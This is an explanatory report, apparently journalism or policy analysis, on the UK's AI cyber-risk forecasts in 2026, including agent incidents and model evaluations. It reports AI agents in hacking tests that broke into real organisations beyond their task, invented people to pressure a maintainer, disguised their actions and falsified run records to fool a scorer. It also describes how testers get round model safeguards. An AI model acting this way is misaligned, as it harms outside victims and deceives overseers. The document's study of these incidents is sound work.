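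He then gave some reasons for calm. Every incident had come from testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some operators had misconfigured the test, set an impossible task or told the model that it was in a simulation. He said that established security measures for agents, along with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He meant measures for the people running the agents, such as those the NCSC recommended in August. But he said the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards.

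Most of the response he described was already under way. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The NCSC was developing Cyber Shield, a long-term national defence system against AI-enabled attacks. Narayan also cited the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million for the wider economy. He promised less on agents themselves, saying that he and the Security Minister would "consider" whether official security frameworks needed clearer or stronger protections for increasingly autonomous systems.

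### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the incidents happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a software weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution.

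In July, agents stuck on such tasks began to help each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

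The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most had already got their flags by cheating, and they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The agents started with login credentials from a public dataset, then exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained further credentials and some internal data. Agents also accessed a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform, and took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

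Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company announced its part in it on 21 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

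Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their totals are approximate, but the main facts don't depend on them, because OpenAI separately describes the message board and the attack.

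### Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April.

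The task each time was to capture a flag in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. Three different models then behaved in three different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the company as real, and it carried on.
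- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines, one of them at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but talked itself out of the idea that it was there, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
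- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published. Neither had noticed.

Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

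Anthropic found milder cases, some of them on federal, state or local government websites in the United States. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published three days before Narayan's speech, covers models that submitted sensitive forms or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which is close to what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies, but did not name them.

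IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," although it had none. This was not a breach, since anyone may fill in a police form, but a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them at an innocent person.

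### The AI Security Institute's own incident

In late July, agents also behaved this way during AISI's own hacking exercise, which required them to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

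Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, to give them the same resources as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The worst sequence involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. A Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

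AISI found no resulting harm, although it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut everything down within an hour. That was quick compared with the other cases, but the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

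The institute accepts part of the blame. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly. AISI published its account on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

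The agents were running on a British government body's systems, but this was not the breach Narayan later predicted. Like OpenAI, Britain operated agents that bothered other people.

### What the cases have in common

| Incident | Task | What the agents reached | Known harm | Time to discovery | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hacking test | Hugging Face's servers, an application on Modal, OpenAI's own research systems | Copied private code, credentials and some internal data | Eight days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
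| Anthropic's four break-ins | Hacking tests | Live systems of outside organisations | Stolen credentials, exposed company data, malicious code on 15 machines | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one | Anthropic on 30 July and 9 September |
| AISI | Hacking test | An open-source project and its maintainer, among others | None found | Three days | AISI on 4 August |
| Anthropic's milder cases | Evaluations and internal use | Outside websites, some of them US government ones | "Minimal", in Anthropic's words | Not published for most cases | Anthropic on 9 October |

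None of these agents was working for a customer. The models in the hacking tests ran without the filters that the companies put on their products, and both companies say those protections would have blocked or detected what happened. That is plausible, but the companies have mostly searched their own tests, so the lack of customer cases is weaker evidence than it first appears. The sources Anthropic listed for its scan of 481 million transcripts were its research teams, evaluations and training environments.

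Agents have also broken into systems when nobody had set them a hacking exercise. OpenAI's Medicare agent was looking up medical spending. OpenAI also describes an earlier agent that, in May, used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing data file about proteins. Both cases are counterexamples to Anthropic's argument in September that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because nobody there is telling Claude to carry out a cyber attack.

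Most of the agents got in by simple methods. In the three break-ins it reported in July, Anthropic found weak passwords, pages that should have required a login and other well-known weaknesses, but no complex ones. The main exception is Hugging Face, where the exposed credentials were only the first step and the agents had to find new flaws to get further. Narayan said the victims had all met their countries' standards. If he was right, those standards allow weaknesses that an agent can find with basic techniques.

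The break-ins took a long time to find, mostly because nobody was looking for them. Of the victims described here, only Hugging Face seems to have noticed before the developer got in touch. Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare breach were found only because both companies searched old records after the Hugging Face incident. The cluster of cases in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflects when people began to check, and other cases probably remain undiscovered.

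METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. At present the public depends largely on what each company decides to look for and publish, so the companies that have published the most incidents may not be the ones that have had the most.

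### Loss of control, or poor containment?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified there and stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

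Others saw little that was new. Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts think familiar security and policy measures can largely control these risks. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI did, and AISI, which has no product to sell, published a report that embarrassed itself.

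Poor containment is a much better explanation. If Anthropic and Irregular had checked the internet connection, their four break-ins would not have happened. If OpenAI had stopped its test in June, Hugging Face would probably have been spared. AISI deliberately left a way out. Narayan also blamed poor containment in his statement to Parliament.

But bad containment explains only how the agents got out, not what they did next, and the evidence on their behaviour has become less favourable to the developers. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", what they were told about being in a simulation. By September, Anthropic was calling their actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Its researchers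 had altered the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still took offensive actions.

The Hugging Face agents' actions are even harder to excuse. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Many others joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

Whether any of this counts as *loss of control* in the British government's sense depends on whether the agents evaded human oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents came close to doing so. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own runs, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer rather than the staff, but a false record misleads anyone who reads it later.

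Anthropic pointed out that Claude never tried to hide its actions in the four break-ins. That assessment did not cover the AISI incident, where the same Mythos 5 model disguised its actions after somebody objected. Anthropic later examined those runs separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people, and called the evidence mixed.

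The Medicare breach was therefore one of the milder cases. Its agent worked alone, as far as anyone has reported, and left a test file, whereas agents in other cases took credentials or invented people. The Hugging Face case could have frightened Narayan's audience more, but Medicare was the better example for a minister because it involved a government website and a task unrelated to hacking.

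## How likely is such a breach, on the evidence?

When British intelligence analysts call something "likely", they mean it has a probability of about 55 to 75%. The range comes from the probability yardstick, a scale that analysts use so readers don't have to guess how sure they are. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees standards for government analysts, publishes the scale.

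| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, says the agency applies the yardstick to every assessment, judgement or prediction. Nothing shows that Narayan was doing the same. The scale includes neither "inevitable" nor "extremely likely", the phrase he used in November. He also didn't give a date, which matters because a 60% chance of a breach by Christmas is a much bolder forecast than a 60% chance of one by 2040.

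### Why some breach somewhere is nearly certain

The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how many organisations are counted. Suppose each of *n* organisations has a probability *p* of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. Each avoids a breach with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

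Some invented figures show the effect. If 18 government departments each have a 5% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one suffers a breach is about 60%. If 300 public bodies each have a 1% chance, it is about 95%, because there are so many more of them. On the yardstick, a breach is "likely" for the departments and "almost certain" for the 300 bodies, so the strength of Narayan's prediction depends on whom he meant by "our own".

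The real figures for businesses are far higher than 5%. In the official Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. Ministers were citing that result in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UK government launches cyber resilience measures amid AI-related risks*. At that rate, the chance that ten unconnected firms all get through a year untouched is less than 0.5%.

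The survey relies on what firms notice and are willing to report, so it misses intrusions that the victim never spotted, like the Medicare one. Its 43% figure counts attacks as well as breaches and can include a firm that only received a fraudulent email nobody fell for, so the share that suffered an actual breach must be lower.

The NCSC's caseload is a better guide to serious incidents. In the year to 31 August 2026, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80, or about three a fortnight, were "nationally significant" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Computer Weekly reported in June that, according to NCSC head Richard Horne, the agency had also managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May. Critical national infrastructure means the systems a country can't do without,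 such as power, water and hospitals.

At least one breach in Britain is therefore close to certain in any year, and this was true before AI agents existed. Estimating the likelihood of a serious breach by an agent acting alone requires separate evidence.

### When organisations share a weakness

The formula wrongly assumes that each organisation's risk of a breach is independent of the others'. Public bodies buy the same software, use the same suppliers and often put off the same updates. A critical flaw in widely used software therefore exposes thousands of organisations on the same day. In late October, governments and companies were working on urgent updates because of two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). AI had helped to find the flaws,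 which could in theory let an intruder control a web server without a password.

Suppose that in one year out of twenty, a shared flaw gives each of the 18 departments a 50% chance of a breach, and that in other years each has a chance of about 2.6%. Each department's average chance is still 5% a year. But the chance of at least one breach in a year drops from 60% to about 41%, because more of the breaches fall in the same few years. The chance that five or more departments suffer breaches in one year rises from about 0.15% to about 5%.

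Shared weaknesses therefore make Narayan's literal prediction slightly less likely to come true in any given year, but they make a national emergency, which is what the government has to plan for, much more likely.

AI can also make every organisation easier to break into at the same time. If better tools doubled the yearly risk for each of the 300 public bodies from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one breach would rise only from 95% to 99.8%, but the expected number of breaches would double from three to six. The number of breaches and the harm they do are therefore a better guide to the danger from AI than whether one happens.

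### What the newest models can do

The best public evidence on how far AI is raising the risk comes from AISI's tests. Among other things, AISI tracks how long the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided would take a human expert. In December 2025, its Frontier AI Trends Report estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. The estimate is now a year old and predates all the models in AISI's latest test.

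That test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. It imitates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI had planted a route into the earlier network, but in Zero Energy a model had to find weaknesses that the designers had not created on purpose.

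AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, and a technical fault ended the other run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI also saw the models form and test hypotheses about the network and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

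Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can reliably breach this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are little evidence of how many others the model could breach. AISI would need to test it on many different ranges, with one or two runs on each, to estimate that.

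The low cost matters more for the forecast than the speed does. Attempts on all 300 of the imaginary public bodies, at $168 each, would cost about $50,000. Real networks are usually bigger and would probably cost more to attack, but a criminal gang that expects large ransoms could afford even ten times as much. A human team with the same skills has to choose its targets, which protects the ones that aren't worth its time.

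AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI can't say whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or managed to do harm. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, but no login details. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models should not get these results. On the other hand, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and it tested only OpenAI's models.

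The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies quotes its main judgement, that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British organisations' networks. Those most at risk fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a fuller standard for essential services. Haigh thought such attacks would probably be detectable. He also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

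"Possible – perhaps likely" does not fit the probability yardstick, which has no band for "possible". The post also gives neither a date nor the size of the "proportion". The phrase is a judgement about what the models could do if somebody aimed them at British networks. Estimating the likelihood of a breach also requires a judgement about who would do that.

The NCSC expects that anyone will be able to download models with comparable skills at some point in 2027, based on AISI's finding that downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the company that made it cannot cut them off for misuse, as it can with customers who use its model over the internet.

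### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC published its formal forecasts a month before the Zero Energy results. Its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends and projects them to 2028. In its annual review, the agency judges it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will be using AI routinely in cyber operations by then.

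On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, so the NCSC allowed at least a one in ten chance that no such attack would happen. The headline of its own press release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*, omitted that uncertainty. So did the Straits Times headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), though the Reuters report underneath kept "highly likely". Narayan's October warning had also lost its qualifications, but the NCSC dropped this one itself.

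The forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because the NCSC predicted an attack but did not say that it would succeed or cause power cuts. A single attack on one operator would fulfil the forecast, as long as the malware used AI in some way. There were 200 incidents around critical infrastructure in five months, so criminals will have plenty of opportunities to try.

Horne made a broader prediction in his speech on 3 November. He said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick either, and could mean anything from one chance in five to a strong expectation. He said AI could find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, but had not invented new ways to attack. The annual review supports him on this. Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen credentials or deception, and 88% of incidents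 at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", meaning a 25 to 35% chance, and expected skilled people to stay involved, though it also warned that "Technical surprise is likely." Nineteen months later, two models had attacked a fairly well-secured network from start to finish without human help. This does not quite disprove the forecast, because an advanced attack normally has to get past active defenders, and Zero Energy had none. But the NCSC now tells organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, which would include its own forecast.

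### Does AI help attackers more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

An agent does best when it gets clear feedback on whether each step worked, and an attacker's agent usually does. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains Chismon's argument that an exploit either works or it doesn't, and malware either "calls home" or stays silent. A defender who changes a firewall rule and sees no intrusion that week has learned almost nothing, because there may have been no attack.

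Mistakes also tend to harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses a little time, and an agent can try again. A defender's agent works on live systems that people depend on. If it installs a bad update or blocks the wrong connection, it can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. He regards making automatic defensive actions safe enough as an unsolved problem.

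Six weeks later, the NCSC was more hopeful in its annual review. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's belief that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that this advantage "is not a given" and takes investment and discipline.

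These two positions are compatible, since Chismon was describing what defenders can safely automate now and the review was describing an advantage they could gain if they worked for it. Chismon's position is the better guide for the next year or so. But AI already helps defenders in one important way, by finding flaws before attackers do. Horne said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month, and the government's own trials have turned up hundreds of possible weaknesses in its networks.

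A fix protects only the organisations that install it. Publishing one also tells attackers where the flaw was, and the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a flaw becoming public and somebody exploiting it had already shrunk to days. It expected AI to shorten that time further and to open a divide between systems that keep up and a large proportion that don't. In December it asked for fixes to internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". A well-run bank might manage that, but a hospital can't if its equipment is no longer updated by the supplier, and the large number of newly published flaws may leave it worse off.

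### Has the rise in attacks begun?

For most of 2026 there was little sign that attacks were increasing, as they should be if AI helps attackers this much. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but on 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. He reported much the same on 3 November, the day of Horne's warning.

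This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because capable models had been available for months and criminals had good reason to use them. They may have lacked access to the best models, or safeguards may have hindered them. Their old methods may also have worked well enough that they saw no need to change.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a person direct AI agents to attack a target. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the agency as having seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap downloadable models or illicitly resold access to better ones.

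Both reports can be right. Martin was comparing the total number of attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the NCSC was describing one type of attack. If criminals who would have attacked anyway have switched to AI agents, agent-assisted attacks would rise sharply without much change in the total. The number of agent-assisted attacks may also still be small, even after a marked rise, if there were very few to begin with. The annual review's figures can't be used to settle the question because they stop on 31 August, just before the rise began.

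The NCSC found nothing novel in these attacks. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders therefore need little new knowledge, but this is less reassuring about the probability of a breach, because organisations have failed to prevent preventable attacks for decades. The annual review found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that had an available fix, which the victim had not installed in time. Attackers who can cheaply test every system will find more of the vulnerable ones.

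### Agents acting on their own

Nearly all of this evidence is about people. It supports Narayan's November prediction, about breaches in the public and private sectors, much better than his October one, which he illustrated with Medicare.

| Evidence | Whom it concerns | Bearing on agents that act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Breaches Survey | Mostly human attackers | Almost none |
| NCSC annual review and Horne's speech, 3 November | Criminals and hostile states, some using AI | Shows how many weak systems an agent might meet |
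| Chismon's post, September | Human attackers and defenders using agents | Explains why agents are good at getting in |
| NCSC post, 24 November | Human attackers directing agents | Little, because people chose the targets |
| AISI's Zero Energy test and the NCSC's response, 1 December | Agents that AISI told to attack | Shows what agents can do, but not what they would do unasked |
| The incidents of summer 2026 | Agents that went beyond their task | Direct evidence, but with no reliable rate |

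Only the summer's incidents are direct evidence about the October prediction, and they were not limited to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Martin wrote in September that models from Google and Meta had also reached real-world systems during security tests. Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Four of the biggest developers have had the same kind of accident within a few months, so another one somewhere is very likely.

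Whether the next break-in involves Britain, and whether it does serious harm, is much less certain. Suppose, in another invented example, that agents worldwide break into twenty outside systems a year, that one in 25 of those systems is British, and that one break-in in 20 does serious harm. Britain should then expect 0.8 break-ins a year, which gives about a 55% chance of at least one, just enough to count as "likely". It should expect only 0.04 serious break-ins a year, which gives about a 4% chance of at least one, a "remote chance". A journalist who confused the two events would misstate the probability by a factor of fourteen.

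None of those three inputs is known, though the share of serious cases is perhaps the easiest to estimate. Companies have disclosed about ten break-ins by agents, if each company Gemini entered counts separately, and none is known to have seriously harmed the public. But ten is a small sample, and it leaves out any undiscovered cases. If one in four such break-ins were serious, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in the first ten.

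The risk could rise or fall as models become more skilled. If it tried to break into a British ministry, an agent that can get through Zero Energy would have less trouble than the one that got into the Medicare portal. AISI's results apply most directly to models with their safeguards off, which is how developers ran theirs in the summer's hacking tests. But developers now know what to look for, and they can cut off a test's internet connection much faster than Britain can repair every old server an agent might find.

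## Can Britain test the models before they are released?

Britain can test the most advanced AI models before release only if their developers agree to share them. Most of those developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the AI Security Institute. That obstacle had gone by 12 October, and Narayan announced in the speech containing his warning that the institute was testing the latest models.

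Narayan explained why he paired the two in his written statement that day, telling MPs that the government "cannot rely solely on" AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. A company loses money for every week it delays a new model, so it has a reason to find its own tests reassuring. Companies also make honest mistakes. Anthropic overlooked a break-in the first time it searched its records, and OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the Medicare break-in.

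Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the science committee, had already pressed him on this in the House of Commons letter of 4 September. She asked how confident the government was in developers' own checks and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

### How Britain lost its early access and got it back

Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cyber security, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies".

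The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the request to White House concern about the cyber risks of more capable models. A model that is good at finding weaknesses is most useful to a defender before attackers have anything similar. Britain wanted early access partly for the same reason, but the request meant it would get the models after the United States.

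Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. It announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model. The company had no legal duty to share anything with Britain and had good reason to stay on good terms with the US government. According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

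British ministers were apparently working on the problem before Politico's story appeared. Narayan told MPs that the government had spent the past few weeks working on access with the companies and American officials. The talks began at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles hosted AI developers in mid-September, about a week before the story, and continued at the UN General Assembly in New York. *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the King planned to address executives from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His public message was broader than access for British testers. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reported that he urged the executives to keep AI under control and beneficial for people and the planet.

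Burnham met President Trump at the UN on 22 September. Narayan did not say who had discussed the models with whom, so it is hard to tell which of these conversations made a difference.

On 11 October, the day before the Imperial speech, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), also from Reuters, described this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

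*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first story, so the interruption was probably longer.

Narayan said the talks were meant to "retain" access, and never told MPs that Britain had lost it. He also confirmed that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is Google's model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming it did not show that either company had started sharing again. The plural "models" suggests that AISI was evaluating others too.

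At the Bloomberg event on 3 November, he refused to say how long the access would last, Stan reported. That was realistic, because a request from Washington had already interrupted it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare for losing early access by relying on it less. For example, they would like the institute to help build a British industry of independent testing firms and to research ways of tracing what agents do. This would give it plenty to do if Washington changed its mind again. But if AISI had to wait for a model's release, it would start learning what the model could do on the same day as everyone else, including criminals.

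### What an evaluation covers

On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its work in general terms as research into what advanced AI can do, how it affects society and how to reduce the risks. Narayan said the current evaluations would identify risks early and test safeguards. Evaluations can cover a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its behaviour as an agent, each of which needs a different kind of test.

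Testers measure dangerous capabilities by finding out how much a model could help someone do harm. They often switch off its safeguards, since they can't measure its skill if it refuses. They then set it tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, as in the Zero Energy test, and count how often it succeeds. AISI has written free software for running such tests, called Inspect, which institutes in several other countries also use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Using the same software makes it easier for testers to repeat each other's work.

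To test a model's safeguards, the testers leave them on and try to get round them. They might present a harmful request as part of a novel, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. If a trick works, the developer can try to block it before releasing the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests.

Tests of an agent's behaviour are the most relevant to the Medicare breach. The testers give the agent a harmless task, put an obstacle in its way and watch what it does. The gardening club's withdrawn report, with the password in an old newsletter, would make a good test. The agent would pass if it reported the file as unavailable and fail if it found the password and used it.

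Such tests are hard to make convincing. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. A model can also mistake real targets for part of a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it considered and then rejected the idea that they were real.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in every million runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, but a developer that ran the agent a billion times should expect about a thousand break-ins. Testers can improve their odds by choosing tasks in which the agent is more likely to overstep, but a clean result from a short evaluation is still weak evidence of what will happen over billions of runs.

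### What AISI can do with a bad result

AISI can tell the developer what it found, brief ministers, warn the NCSC and publish its findings. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so the developer decides whether to release a model that AISI thinks is too dangerous. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

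The committee listed ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. No other regulator is obviously placed to fill these gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the laws as "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate AI regulation. The Joint Committee also complained that the law does not target the companies that create the systems.

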